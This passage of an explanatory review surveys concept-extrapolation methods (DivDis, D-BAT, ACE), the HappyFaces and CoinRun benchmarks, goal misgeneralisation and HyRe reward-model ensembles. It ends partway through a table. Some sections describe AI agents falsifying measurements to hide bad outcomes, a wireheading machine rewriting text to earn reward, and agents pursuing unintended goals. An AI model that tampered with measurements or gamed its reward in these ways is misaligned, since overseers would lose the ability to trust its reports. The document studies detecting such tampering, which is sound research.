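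### Later attempts at better coverage

David Yunis's 2026 doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tests several losses, other than those of DivDis and D-BAT, for widening the range of features that networks learn. For image classification, ensembles whose members were trained to differ in which examples they treat as similar did substantially better on unfamiliar data than ensembles whose members differed only in their random seeds. For language models, Yunis could not find a version of this loss that beat the random-seed ensembles. Three other approaches, including one that gives extra weight to text that earlier models predicted badly, made no significant difference either.

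Those experiments are only indirect evidence on this problem, because they measure how well an ensemble performs on new data, not whether one member has learned a particular concept. They are still a reason for caution in extending results with images to language.

Rubinstein and colleagues had their models disagree on hard training images because a separate set of unlabelled images is often unavailable at ImageNet's scale. The resulting ensembles classified several altered versions of ImageNet more accurately. The method would probably not recover a concept that is completely correlated with another, because even the hardest training photographs would then show cows only on grass and camels only on sand.

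Larger pretrained models could make the problem easier or harder. The networks that Benoit and colleagues tested had been trained on nothing beyond ImageNet before the task, and models trained on far more data may already represent many more of the concepts people use. But larger networks also learn shortcuts to disagreement more easily, as Pagliardini and colleagues observed. The ten-network comparison suggests that people will have to test each model on each task to find which effect is stronger.

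### What "all training-consistent hypotheses" can mean

No method learns all the training-consistent hypotheses, of which there may be as many as 2ⁿ on n unlabelled images. DivDis and D-BAT learn a handful, and which ones they learn depends on the architecture, the pretraining, the loss and the unlabelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues aim only to find the best hypothesis among the few simplest. Asking a person works if the intended concept is one of the simplest for that network. Armstrong's belief that the intended reading ranks close behind the wireheading one is a similar bet. The Waterbirds results suggest that the chance of finding the intended concept depends heavily on what the network learned beforehand.

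People can check whether a set of hypotheses includes a concept they have already thought of. They label images on which the concept and the hypotheses should differ, and see whether any hypothesis matches their labels. The collage test did this for four features that the researchers had put in the collages themselves. But if both of a hospital's classifiers relied on a drain that nobody had noticed, they would agree on the X-rays of untreated patients, who have no drain, and would never flag those X-rays for review.

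## ACE: disagreement on only part of the new data

DivDis works best when two concepts are independent in the target data, and D-BAT when they always conflict, but real datasets may fit neither description. Daniels and colleagues designed ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation") for such datasets. It trains heads to disagree on a limited share of the target data and lets them agree on the rest.

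### Recovering every concept before choosing one

The formal problem starts with F concepts, C₁ to C_F, each a function from inputs to labels. They all give the same label to every source input but differ on some target inputs. One of them, C, is the intended concept. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. Concept extrapolation means producing a classifier f that makes

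P_T(f(x) ≠ C(x))

as small as possible, where P_T is the probability for an input x drawn at random from the target distribution. Franklin and colleagues had defined the term only informally.

Nothing the learner receives identifies C, so no training procedure can reliably solve this problem on its own. Daniels and colleagues therefore set an intermediate goal, which they call diverse generalization. The learner must produce F classifiers, each matching a different concept on the target data. With cows and camels, one classifier would identify the animal and another the ground, and a person could then choose the one they want.

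Under this goal, an accurate ground classifier counts for as much as an accurate animal classifier, because the training labels fit both concepts and a user might want either. Learning the second concept accurately also makes the questions more useful. If one head follows the ground only loosely, the heads will disagree on some photographs because of that head's mistakes, and labelling those photographs will do little to identify which concept the person meant.

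### How training works

Like DivDis, ACE uses a shared body with two heads, and both heads learn the source labels in the ordinary way. The user supplies a lower bound on how often the heads disagree on the target data, such as a guess that the concepts differ on at least 10% of the new images. With labels 0 and 1, the heads can disagree in two directions (0 and 1, or 1 and 0), and the user can divide the bound between these directions.

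1. For every image, compute the probability that the first head answers 0 and the second answers 1, and the probability of the reverse.
2. In each direction, select the images with the highest probability. The number selected is the bound for that direction times the size of the batch, rounded down.
3. Train the heads to give those different answers on the selected images, and ignore the other images.

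For an image selected in the first direction, the loss is −log p₁(0) − log p₂(1), which is the ordinary training loss for a first label of 0 and a second label of 1. In the experiments, each batch of photographs had 64 target images, so a bound of 0.1, split evenly, selects three images in each direction, and a bound of 0.5 selects sixteen.

Suppose a batch has only four photographs and the bound selects one in each direction. Early in training, the heads might give these probabilities.

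| Photograph | First head, "cow" | Second head, "cow" | First "cow", second "camel" | First "camel", second "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Camel on sand | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Camel on grass | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Cow on sand | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Both heads' predictions favour the ground over the animal, the second's slightly less than the first's. ACE selects the camel on grass in one direction and the cow on sand in the other, each with a loss of −log 0.28, or about 1.27. Reducing that loss pushes the first head further towards the ground and the second towards the animal, so a small difference between the heads determines which concept each will learn.

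Training a model on its own predictions, called self-training, can reinforce mistakes. If the heads first happened to differ over the photographs' brightness, ACE would enlarge that difference instead. To reduce the risk, Daniels and colleagues start the bound at zero and raise it by equal steps after each pass through the data. The heads learn the source labels first, then separate on the few images where they already differ most, and only later on the rest.

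ACE also discourages the uncertain answers that DivDis permits. Two heads that give every photograph a 50% chance of being a cow have a loss of −log ¼, or 1.39, on every selected image.

### When the true concepts get the lowest loss

A loss for this problem should at least not penalise the true concepts. Daniels and colleagues call a loss proper if the true concepts reach its lowest possible value. They prove three propositions about the target-data terms of the three methods in the case of two concepts.

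- DivDis's loss is proper only if the disagreement rate equals q₁(0)q₂(1) + q₁(1)q₂(0), where q₁(0) is the share of target data that the first concept labels 0, and so on. This is the rate at which two independent concepts would differ. It equals 0.5 when both concepts are balanced.
- D-BAT's loss is proper only if the disagreement rate is 1.
- ACE's loss is proper exactly when the assumed bound in each direction is no higher than the true share of conflicts in that direction.

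A set of 100 new photographs might contain 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass. The two concepts, animal and ground, are then both balanced and differ on 10% of the photographs. One classifier labels every photograph by its animal, and the other labels every photograph by its ground.

Using natural logarithms, their mutual information is log 2 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.9 log 0.9 ≈ 0.693 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37 nats. DivDis could reduce this to zero by making the classifiers differ on 50 photographs, but the true concepts differ on only 10.

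D-BAT penalizes this pair heavily for the 90 photographs on which the classifiers agree. If both classifiers are completely certain, the chance that they give different answers on those photographs is zero, and the penalty, −log 0, is infinite. If each is 99% certain, the average penalty over all 100 photographs is about 3.5. A pair that disagreed on every photograph with the same certainty would have an average penalty of 0.02.

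With a bound of 0.1 split evenly between the two directions, ACE selects five photographs in each. The true classifiers rank the ten real conflicts first, so ACE selects exactly those, and the penalty is zero.

| | Penalty for the true pair | What also gives the lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.37 nats | any pair with independent answers |
| D-BAT | unbounded | any pair that always differs |
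| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 0 | any pair that differs with certainty on five photographs in each direction |

An overestimate is dangerous. If the user had guessed 0.2, ACE would have selected ten photographs in each direction, including ten in total on which animal and ground agree. The true pair would then have an unbounded penalty, as under D-BAT.

An underestimate keeps the loss proper but makes it less informative. Suppose the concepts differ on 50 photographs and the bound is still 0.1. A second head that disagrees with the ground classifier on only ten of them can incur no penalty, even though it is wrong about the animal in the other forty. A bound of zero turns ACE into ordinary training, which is also proper because the true concepts fit the source labels. Daniels and colleagues say that being proper is necessary but not sufficient. The best bound is as high as possible without exceeding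 the true rate.

The third proposition also assumes that ACE ranks a whole fixed data set at once. In practice, it ranks one batch at a time, and the number of conflicts varies between batches. If 5% of images conflict in each direction, a batch of 64 contains 3.2 of each kind on average, and a correct bound makes ACE select three. About 37% of batches will contain fewer than three conflicts in a given direction, so ACE will sometimes train the heads to differ on an image where the concepts agree. This is another reason to guess a little low.

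### Six data sets at five disagreement rates

To see how much this matters in practice, Daniels and colleagues tested the three methods on six completely correlated data sets. These were Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC, the two-label version of MultiNLI-CC, the two sets of joined images, and a version of the points in a square. In this last set, each quarter's points were packed tightly around its centre so that they resembled two yes-or-no features. They adjusted the target data so that the concepts differed on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of it. They ran ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, and trained every configuration from three random seeds.

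They scored each method on both concepts, using labelled test data to match heads to concepts, and measured the gain over ordinary training. DivDis did best at a disagreement rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both became less accurate away from those rates. These results agree with the propositions and with Benoit and colleagues' earlier findings on joined images.

ACE 0.5, the version with a bound of 0.5, beat every other method at rates of 50% and above, which included the rates that suited DivDis and D-BAT. Below 50% it did poorly because its bound was too high. ACE 0.1 was the best method at 10% but lost accuracy as the rate rose. A user who expected conflicts in half of the photographs but got them in a tenth would therefore have done better with a bound of 0.1.

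Raising the bound gradually helped ACE 0.5 a good deal at low disagreement rates, probably because the heads had time to separate properly before the bound became too high. It made only a modest difference to ACE 0.1.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to D-BAT. D-BAT trains complete networks one after the other, and each got half the allotted passes through the data and half the batch size. The researchers also chose the weight on each method's disagreement term at the data sets' default disagreement rates, mostly near 50%, and kept that weight when they changed the rate. D-BAT's weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.3. A smaller weight might have suited it better when few images were real conflicts, since Pagliardini and colleagues had sometimes needed very small weights.

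The conflicts in the realistic data sets are also lopsided. In CelebA-CC at a disagreement rate of 50%, dark-haired women make up 49% of the target portraits and blond men 1%. Splitting a bound of just 0.1 equally between the two directions would require 5% in each, five times the true share of blond men. Daniels and colleagues therefore used one bound for both directions together on the three realistic sets, but kept a separate bound for each direction on the three balanced sets.

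Swapping these choices noticeably lowered accuracy on both kinds of data, so the user must know something about the balance of the conflicts as well as their number. The combined bound also has a drawback. ACE can meet it almost entirely with dark-haired women, and the target loss then does little to train either head on blond men.

All of these experiments used two heads. F concepts with two labels each can give 2^F − 2 mixed patterns of answers, so the number of ways to disagree grows quickly, from 6 with three concepts to 30 with five. Most users would not know nearly enough to set a separate bound for each of 30 patterns.

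### Birds and backgrounds

Some source images in the standard Waterbirds set break the correlation, so the set tests whether ACE still works when the correlation is incomplete. The table gives accuracy in percent. The researchers again used labelled test data to match heads to concepts.

| | Birds, average | Backgrounds, average | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
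| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE 0.5 and DivDis are about equal on birds. Their worst-group accuracies differ by 3.2 points, which is less than the variation between DivDis's runs (±8.1 points). On backgrounds, ACE 0.5 is almost 18 points ahead, so it came much closer to recovering both concepts. The two methods would have been nearly interchangeable for someone who wanted only the bird classifier and had the labels to pick it out.

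Half of the test images show a bird on the "wrong" background, so the bound of 0.5 matched the true proportion exactly. With a bound of 0.1, ACE's worst-group accuracy was only 2.8 points higher than ordinary training's. DivDis also scored far lower here than the 81.0% that Lee and colleagues reported for it on standard Waterbirds without group labels. The two teams tuned DivDis differently, and the gap between their scores for it is much wider than the gap between DivDis and ACE 0.5.

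In a second version of the test, Daniels and colleagues trained one head on bird labels and the other on true background labels. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. They attribute the earlier, lower score to the first network having learned a mixture of the two concepts, because a second network trained to contradict a mixture does not learn either concept on its own. They suspect the same problem explains D-BAT's low scores on the six data sets, because in some of those sets neither concept is much simpler than the other. ACE 0.5 also improved with the background labels, reaching 75.6% on the worst group of birds.

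### Choosing settings without target labels

Daniels and colleagues criticise earlier work for using target labels to choose a method's settings, such as the weight on disagreement or when to stop training. This gives the method information it was supposed to do without.

They also reject Lee and colleagues' alternative, held-out source data, when the correlation is complete, because a network that uses only the background then gets a perfect source score. Source accuracy cannot show that two heads have learned different concepts, though it can show that a head has failed to learn the labels.

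Daniels and colleagues used the total validation loss, which adds the loss on held-out source images to the disagreement loss on held-out target images. It requires no target labels. They then checked both criteria against true test accuracy on five of the data sets.

| | Total validation loss as a guide | Source loss as a guide |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | almost perfect | misleading |
| DivDis | depends on the disagreement rate | uninformative |
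| D-BAT | depends on the disagreement rate | good |

For ACE, a lower source loss went with lower test accuracy. A likely reason is that a head that relies on the easier concept fits the source labels more closely, so choosing by source loss favours heads that have not separated. The total loss works well because ACE's target term resembles an ordinary classification loss on the images where the concepts conflict, so it makes sense to add the two terms with equal weight. DivDis's target term measures mutual information, and there is no clear way to weight that against a classification loss.

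The remaining setting is the bound. In principle, the validation loss should stay about level as the bound rises towards the true disagreement rate, then climb once ACE has to select images on which the concepts agree. A user can train ACE with many bounds and keep the highest one before the climb. Daniels and colleagues tried this on the four image sets, varying the total bound and the bound for the rarer direction. The signal was very strong on the joined images but only moderate on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

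They chose the threshold for how large a climb should count after looking at the true disagreement rates and test accuracies. A hospital with unlabelled X-rays could not do that. It could copy their threshold, but they leave open whether the threshold transfers to other data and models. The search also needs many training runs.

### Falsified measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models for measurement tampering detection, the task of telling an AI agent's real successes from faked ones. A model learns to predict several measurements of what the agent has done. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted data, but in the harder, untrusted data the agent may have falsified them to hide a bad outcome.

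This has the same structure as the cows and camels example. "The outcome was good" and "the measurements indicate a good outcome" are completely correlated in the trusted data but sometimes differ in the untrusted data. It also resembles Armstrong's example of an AI that lowers the readings on carbon dioxide sensors.

The agent never tampers when the outcome is really good, so the concepts can differ in only one direction here. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained the heads to differ only in that direction. They could also tell which head to keep without asking anyone, because the intended head must be the one that answers "no" where the two differ. Using such knowledge during training is probably ACE's clearest practical advantage, since DivDis has no comparable way to do so.

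They tested ACE 0.1 and DivDis on two benchmark tasks with small language models of 350 million and about one billion parameters. A method that looks for cases where the measurements contradict one another came first on both tasks. ACE came within a percentage point of it on one task. On the other, ACE did substantially better than the simple baselines and clearly better than DivDis.

ACE ignored those contradictions and treated the untrusted data as completely unlabelled, so the comparison disadvantages ACE more than the ranking suggests. ACE could be useful if an agent falsified every measurement consistently, leaving no contradictions to find, but these tasks do not test that case separately. Faked successes made up about 10% of the untrusted data, which matches the bound of 0.1, so a user who did not know the rate of tampering might have done worse.

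### Disagreement over the wrong thing

Even with the correct bound, ACE may not learn the right concepts. Its loss specifies how often the heads should differ, but not that they should differ over a feature people care about. Suppose a quarter of the new photographs show a fence and none of the training photographs do. One head could classify by the ground, and the other could do the same but reverse its answer whenever there is a fence. Both would fit the source labels, and they would differ with certainty on a quarter of the target data, so ACE's loss would not favor the animal classifier. A person would then have to choose between two heads that both rely on the ground.

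Daniels and colleagues name this as one of ACE's two fundamental limits, along with its sensitivity to the bound. ACE is less exposed to the problem than D-BAT, whose loss rewards a network for reversing every answer on new data. But in the measurement task, all the untrusted examples were harder than the trusted ones, and the heads could have used that irrelevant difference.

Daniels and colleagues suggest combining ACE with methods that make a network represent old and new data similarly, which would keep the heads from using the fence. That might help, but the animal's appearance in new surroundings is also a difference between old and new data, so a method that removed too many differences could also remove the evidence that separates the concepts.

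### The company behind it

Two of the paper's authors had a commercial stake in ACE. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Rebecca Gorman was the chief executive of Aligned AI, an Oxford start-up, and Armstrong was its chief technology officer. The company had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million, after using an earlier version of ACE to train a game-playing agent, and Gorman told Kahn that a patent was pending. The 2025 paper discloses funding from Aligned AI and a grant from the US National Institute on Aging.

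The stake does not affect the three propositions, since anyone can check the proofs. It matters more for the comparisons, because the inventors of one method tuned the methods it was compared with. Benoit and colleagues re-tested DivDis and D-BAT without including a method of their own. A similar re-test of ACE would be more useful than results on another data set from its inventors.

Armstrong's later plans could make such a re-test harder. In the August 2026 post on value generalisation, he proposes a new research programme and leans towards running it as a company. He expects the research to make AI systems more capable as well as safer, and a company can keep dangerous results private or patent them. An independent ethics board would own the intellectual property and could block its use. He accepts that open academic work gets more scrutiny and trust, but thinks a possible need for secrecy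 reduces those advantages.

The post gives no new scores for ACE but mentions another test. Aligned AI recreated an old machine learning story about a classifier that was supposed to detect tanks in forests. In the story, all of the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days, so the classifier learned to detect dark pictures. Armstrong reports that ACE separated the presence of tanks from the darkness of the pictures.

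He also warns against reading much into such tests, because a modern image model's training data may include enough pictures of tanks in all weathers for the model to pass without any special method. In his view, passing would then show only that someone had added training data until the test conditions were familiar.

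## Two tests of concept extrapolation, HappyFaces and CoinRun

In 2022, Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced HappyFaces, a public dataset that poses the same problem as the tank story, with a printed word in place of the weather. Every image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always carry "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word.

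An algorithm must learn two classifiers from these images, one for the expression and one for the word. Aligned AI treats neither as correct, since the same labels would suit someone who wants to recognise emotions or someone who wants to extract text. In the intended use, the system would show a person a smiling face marked "SAD" and ask for its label. The answer would pick a classifier, which would then label all the other images in which face and word conflict.

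The word can also stand for a reward signal. On AXRP, Armstrong described the images as a toy model of wireheading, in which a machine that earns reward for "happy" images becomes able to change the text. If it had learned to classify images by the word, it could then earn reward by producing unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY".

### Scoring two classifiers at once

HappyFaces has two scores, both based on the disagreement rate, which is the share of unlabelled images where the face and the word conflict. The first score is the lowest disagreement rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of test images right. The second is the average performance at disagreement rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that 1 is perfect. Low rates are harder because the algorithm has few examples of the conflict to learn from. The eventual aim is a method that can detect the conflict from a single image.

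The validation images contain the four combinations in equal numbers, so a classifier that gets the two familiar combinations right and guesses on the other two scores 0.75. Aligned AI counts only performance above that level. Its method, unpublished at the time, scored 0.925 at a disagreement rate of 10%. If all the mistakes were on conflicting images, the classifiers got about 15% of those wrong. The method's average score across disagreement rates from 0% to 30% was 0.903, about three fifths of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score.

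That is a good result for so few conflicts, but Aligned AI designed the test, the scoring rule and the winning method. The comparison method, DivDis, works best at a conflict rate of about 50%, well outside the scored range.

A commenter on the announcement thought the task looked like clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, match two of them to the labelled images, and then label the remaining two. Those two groups can be labelled in four ways, and HappyFaces rewards only two of those ways.

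| Face and word | By expression | By word | Happy only if both are | Happy if either is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| Smiling, "SAD" | happy | sad | sad | happy |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | sad | happy | sad | happy |

All four rules fit the labelled images perfectly. On the validation images, the last two each agree with the expression 75% of the time and with the word 75% of the time, so an algorithm that learned them would score no better than one that guessed. Yet "happy only if both are" is a sensible rule for someone who wants to avoid false positives. Armstrong acknowledged on AXRP that recognising only two readings is "a human judgment of what features are important".

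Another commenter asked how to stop contestants who know the two features from cropping each image and training one classifier on the face and the other on the text. The first commenter answered that this would be cheating in a benchmark but welcome in a product, where customers want engineers to use what they know. Aligned AI replied that it meant HappyFaces as a toy model of a tool that would help such engineers notice when correlated features diverge in a system already in use.

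### A harder face to read

A French public competition soon adapted the idea. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023) asked contestants to classify faces as old or young, with the word "old" or "young" printed on each image. The word matched the face in all 20,000 labelled images and in half of the about 70,000 unlabelled ones. The rules banned labelling images by hand and using pretrained models other than those trained on ImageNet.

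Only the age classifier counted as correct here. Contestants could identify it among their classifiers by submitting predictions to the leaderboard, which reported accuracy on the unlabelled images. A perfect word classifier would score 50% and a perfect age classifier 100%, so one submission could distinguish them. The leaderboard thus took the place of the person answering the question, using about 70,000 hidden labels.

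DivDis scored 64% after training on a subset of the images, even though a 50% disagreement rate suits it. It scored 97% on a practice set that replaced age with hair colour, which is much easier to learn. This gap fits the earlier results with collages, in which DivDis heads did worse as the features became harder. A method that scores well on HappyFaces therefore may not do as well on concepts that are harder to see than a smile.

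### The agent that runs past the coin

The second test uses an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well game-playing agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles and monsters between them kill the agent on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent dies, collects the coin or has taken 1,000 steps.

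"Collect the coin" and "go to the right" are completely correlated in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the ordinary levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. An agent that ran into monsters through incompetence would also miss the coin, so their definition has to separate incompetence from a wrong goal. They compare the probability of the agent's path under a model of agents that seek some goal with its probability under a model of policies with no goal. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and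 its path is more probable under the goal-seeking model.

They checked this definition in a small grid world. A policy that kept walking to where the goal had been in training had a calculated probability of 0.9999 of pursuing a goal. A policy that had memorised one route and acted randomly elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun they relied on watching what the agents did.

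*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same behaviour in a replication. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general lemma that an agent may learn an unintended goal if the training environment does not distinguish it from the intended one.

The coin did slightly influence the agents' behavior. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident, and the trained agents missed it slightly less often than such an agent would. When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents became much more likely to pursue it. In the replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

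Varying the coin's position is a simple fix for anyone who knows that position is the problem, but varying a goal's position doesn't always work so easily. In a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

### How the ACE agent chose

In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Gorman and three co-authors tried to fix the agent without showing it any rewarded examples of moved coins. The standard agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, while the ACE agent went through further stages.

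1. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, heading mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward there.
2. An early, proprietary version of ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from the original levels. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for reaching the coin.
3. A person looked at two images, each of which scored highly under one candidate, and picked the one that deserved the reward.
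4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate's own estimates as its reward.

An agent that usually moves right will sometimes hit a coin in the middle of a level, so the saved images probably included some of the agent touching a coin with no end wall nearby. Those images would serve the same purpose as the cow on sand.

A second version, the "prudent" agent, did not use the person's answer and instead maximised the average of the two candidates. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels with moved coins. The baseline agent randomly alternated between moving right and two diagonal moves to the right.

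| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over baseline, in points | Answers from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | | 0 |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 | 0 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 | 0 |
| ACE | 71.70% | 16.20 | 1 |

The abstract says that the ACE agent "uses no new reward information in the new environment". That is accurate for the prudent agent. But the agent that reached 71.70% was also told by a person whether the correct reward function was the one for the coin or the one for the end of the level, which is information about the reward, even if only one bit. The paper says that later agents will be able to make this choice themselves, and leaves the method to future work.

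The prudent agent pursued both goals rather than choosing between them. It still achieved half of the total improvement over the standard agent, 6.29 of 12.57 points. Averaging can work here because an agent can reach both the coin and the end in a single level. If collecting the coin ends the level, as in the original game, the agent has to reach the end first and then come back for the coin, which may be one reason it collected fewer coins.

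### Is CoinRun solved?

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* overstates its result in the word "solving", since the best agent still failed to get the coin in 28.3% of levels. The paper reports a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent, based on the two agents' gains over random movement, which were 16.20 and 3.63 percentage points. The ACE agent collected about 21% more coins than the standard agent.

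Progress is hard to judge because the baseline, which only moves right, already gets the coin in more than half of the levels. It also moves less skilfully than a trained agent. The researchers think the standard agent's 3.63-point lead over the baseline may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. If so, the standard agent's 59.13% is a better estimate of how often a skilled agent that ignores the coin gets it anyway. Measured from 59.13%, ACE recovered about 31% of the coins that such an agent misses.

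The results lack a comparison with an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins. Without it, we can't tell how many of the remaining failures come from a poor estimate of the reward and how many from the agent dying or getting stuck. The original game was designed so that existing algorithms could learn near-optimal play, which suggests that such an agent would score well above 71.70%. The success rates in Langosco and colleagues' paper can't replace this comparison because, as *CoinRun* notes, the two papers used different baselines and got quite different scores.

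The ACE agent also trained for 100,000 extra steps on the new kind of level, only one two-thousandth of the original training, but the standard agent got no extra training. Giving it the same extra steps, with "reach the end" as the reward, would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence that ACE found the correct interpretation of the goal. In one level, both agents passed the coin. The standard agent then jumped against the right-hand wall forever, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin. An agent whose only goal was to go right would have no reason to turn back, even if it had practised more. In another level, the coin lay close to some monsters. The standard agent stayed on the left, but the ACE agent went straight for the coin, which would end the danger.

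ACE separated the two goals well enough to change what the agent pursued, but only in one game with one pair of goals. The paper goes far beyond this result when it concludes that the method should be able to solve many other such problems and "could scale to a full solution".

### More than two readings of a coin

Langosco and colleagues found evidence that even CoinRun has more than two possible readings. Their agents had one part that chose moves (the actor) and another that estimated future reward (the critic). The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor was also seeking the wall, they made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, even though the critic's estimates were lower beyond it.

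"Go right" and "go to the wall" are thus different goals, and different parts of a single network had learned them. A person who chose an image of the coin over one of the end wall would reject both goals together, which works well if they want the coin. But if someone wanted an agent that explores as far as it can, choosing between those images would not show whether the agent should keep running right or stop at the wall.

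Researchers who know both readings can at least measure each separately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests agents on levels where the true goal and a known proxy require different behaviour, and reports the return for both. Its proxy scores suggest that the failing agents kept the skills they needed but pursued the proxy. The ACE paper could have done the same by reporting how often each agent reached the end of the level.

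The designers of these tests also decide what counts as correct. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The paper calls this misgeneralisation only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems", and the training reward doesn't determine which was intended. HappyFaces handles this better than CoinRun because it gives credit for both of its readings, but its designers still chose those two readings.

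Tests of this kind often skip the step in which a person identifies the right classifier. In their main experiments, Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to match heads to concepts. With two accurate heads and thousands of test images, this matching barely inflates the scores, and it fairly tests whether a method learned both concepts. However, it cannot show whether people would understand what the heads had learned. The CoinRun experiment included a question for a person, but anyone who knew the game could answer it immediately.

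That ease comes from the choice of concepts. Everybody knows what a smile is, and the people who built the ACE agent knew that the coin was the goal before they saw either image. The tests therefore measure whether a method can recover a distinction that people already make, not whether it can handle a case like brain death, in which new circumstances forced doctors to work out what they meant. Testing such a case would require people without a settled view, and their answers could not be scored against a list written in advance.

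### A test without a fixed right answer

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, avoid one of these limits by measuring what agents pursue without treating any choice as correct. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

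They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. The 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that none of the agents had trained on, made 276 possible pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training specified how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often than the other.

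Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. Which feature dominates probably depends on the network and the particular colours and shapes, so a designer cannot assume one kind of feature is always the simpler interpretation.

The agents trained in two stages also remained somewhat attracted to features of their first goal, even when those features played no part in the second. A method that builds its list of readings from the latest rewards alone can miss this. For example, an agent trained on a blue ring and then on a red cross may still favour rings, although no reading of "red cross" includes them.

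The researchers still chose the experiment's short list of colours and shapes, and did not ask anyone which object an agent should have preferred. If an agent had learned to fetch red crosses and then faced a green cross and a red ring, a person might not have had a ready answer.

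## Reward models and language models that keep several readings open

Everyone who knows CoinRun agrees that the coin is the goal, but people who compare a chatbot's answers agree much less about what makes an answer good. One reader wants a short answer, while another wants every caveat. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The comparisons usually come from many people, so a single reward model learns something like their average preference and may not suit any one of them.

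Two concepts fitted the labels in the cow photographs because every photograph that matched one also matched the other. In preference data, the possible readings often conflict and different people favour different ones, so more data of the same kind would not determine which reading suits a particular user.

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) introduce HyRe in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. The method keeps many readings inside one reward model and uses a few examples from the user to weight each reading. Lee and Finn, who both worked on HyRe, had earlier developed DivDis with Yao.

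### A hundred heads on one reward model

HyRe attaches 100 small heads to a pretrained reward model and trains them all on the same comparisons. Each head adds the output of a small network with fixed random weights to the output of a small network that learns. If the fixed network scores a training answer three points too high, the learning network has to subtract three points. Every head must fit the training comparisons, but the corrections need not match the fixed networks' errors on unfamiliar answers, so the heads can differ on those. The heads add only 0.03% to the size of a model with two billion parameters.

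Unlike DivDis, HyRe has no loss term that pushes the heads apart. In early experiments, Lee and colleagues found that such terms could overpower the training labels and produce heads that were varied but inaccurate. (Their appendix describes DivDis as maximising the mutual information between heads, but DivDis minimises it.)

HyRe does not guarantee that its heads will differ. If all 100 learn the same function, changing their weights has no effect. This seems most likely when two concepts are completely correlated and one is much easier to learn, as with the ordinary ensembles that all relied on the digit. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, HyRe raised an ensemble's accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%. DivDis had reached 90.4%, though it also trained on unlabelled images from the new hospital. On four other data sets with natural changes between training and test data, HyRe made almost no difference.

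### Weighting instead of selecting

DivDis keeps the head that gets the most labels right. HyRe keeps all of them and gives head k the weight

w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σⱼ exp(−L_j),

where L_k is the number of the person's examples that the head gets wrong. Suppose there are three heads, and a user has said which answer is better in two pairs. The last column gives each head's probability that answer X is better than answer Y in a new pair.

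| Head | Mistakes | exp(−L) | Weight | Probability for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
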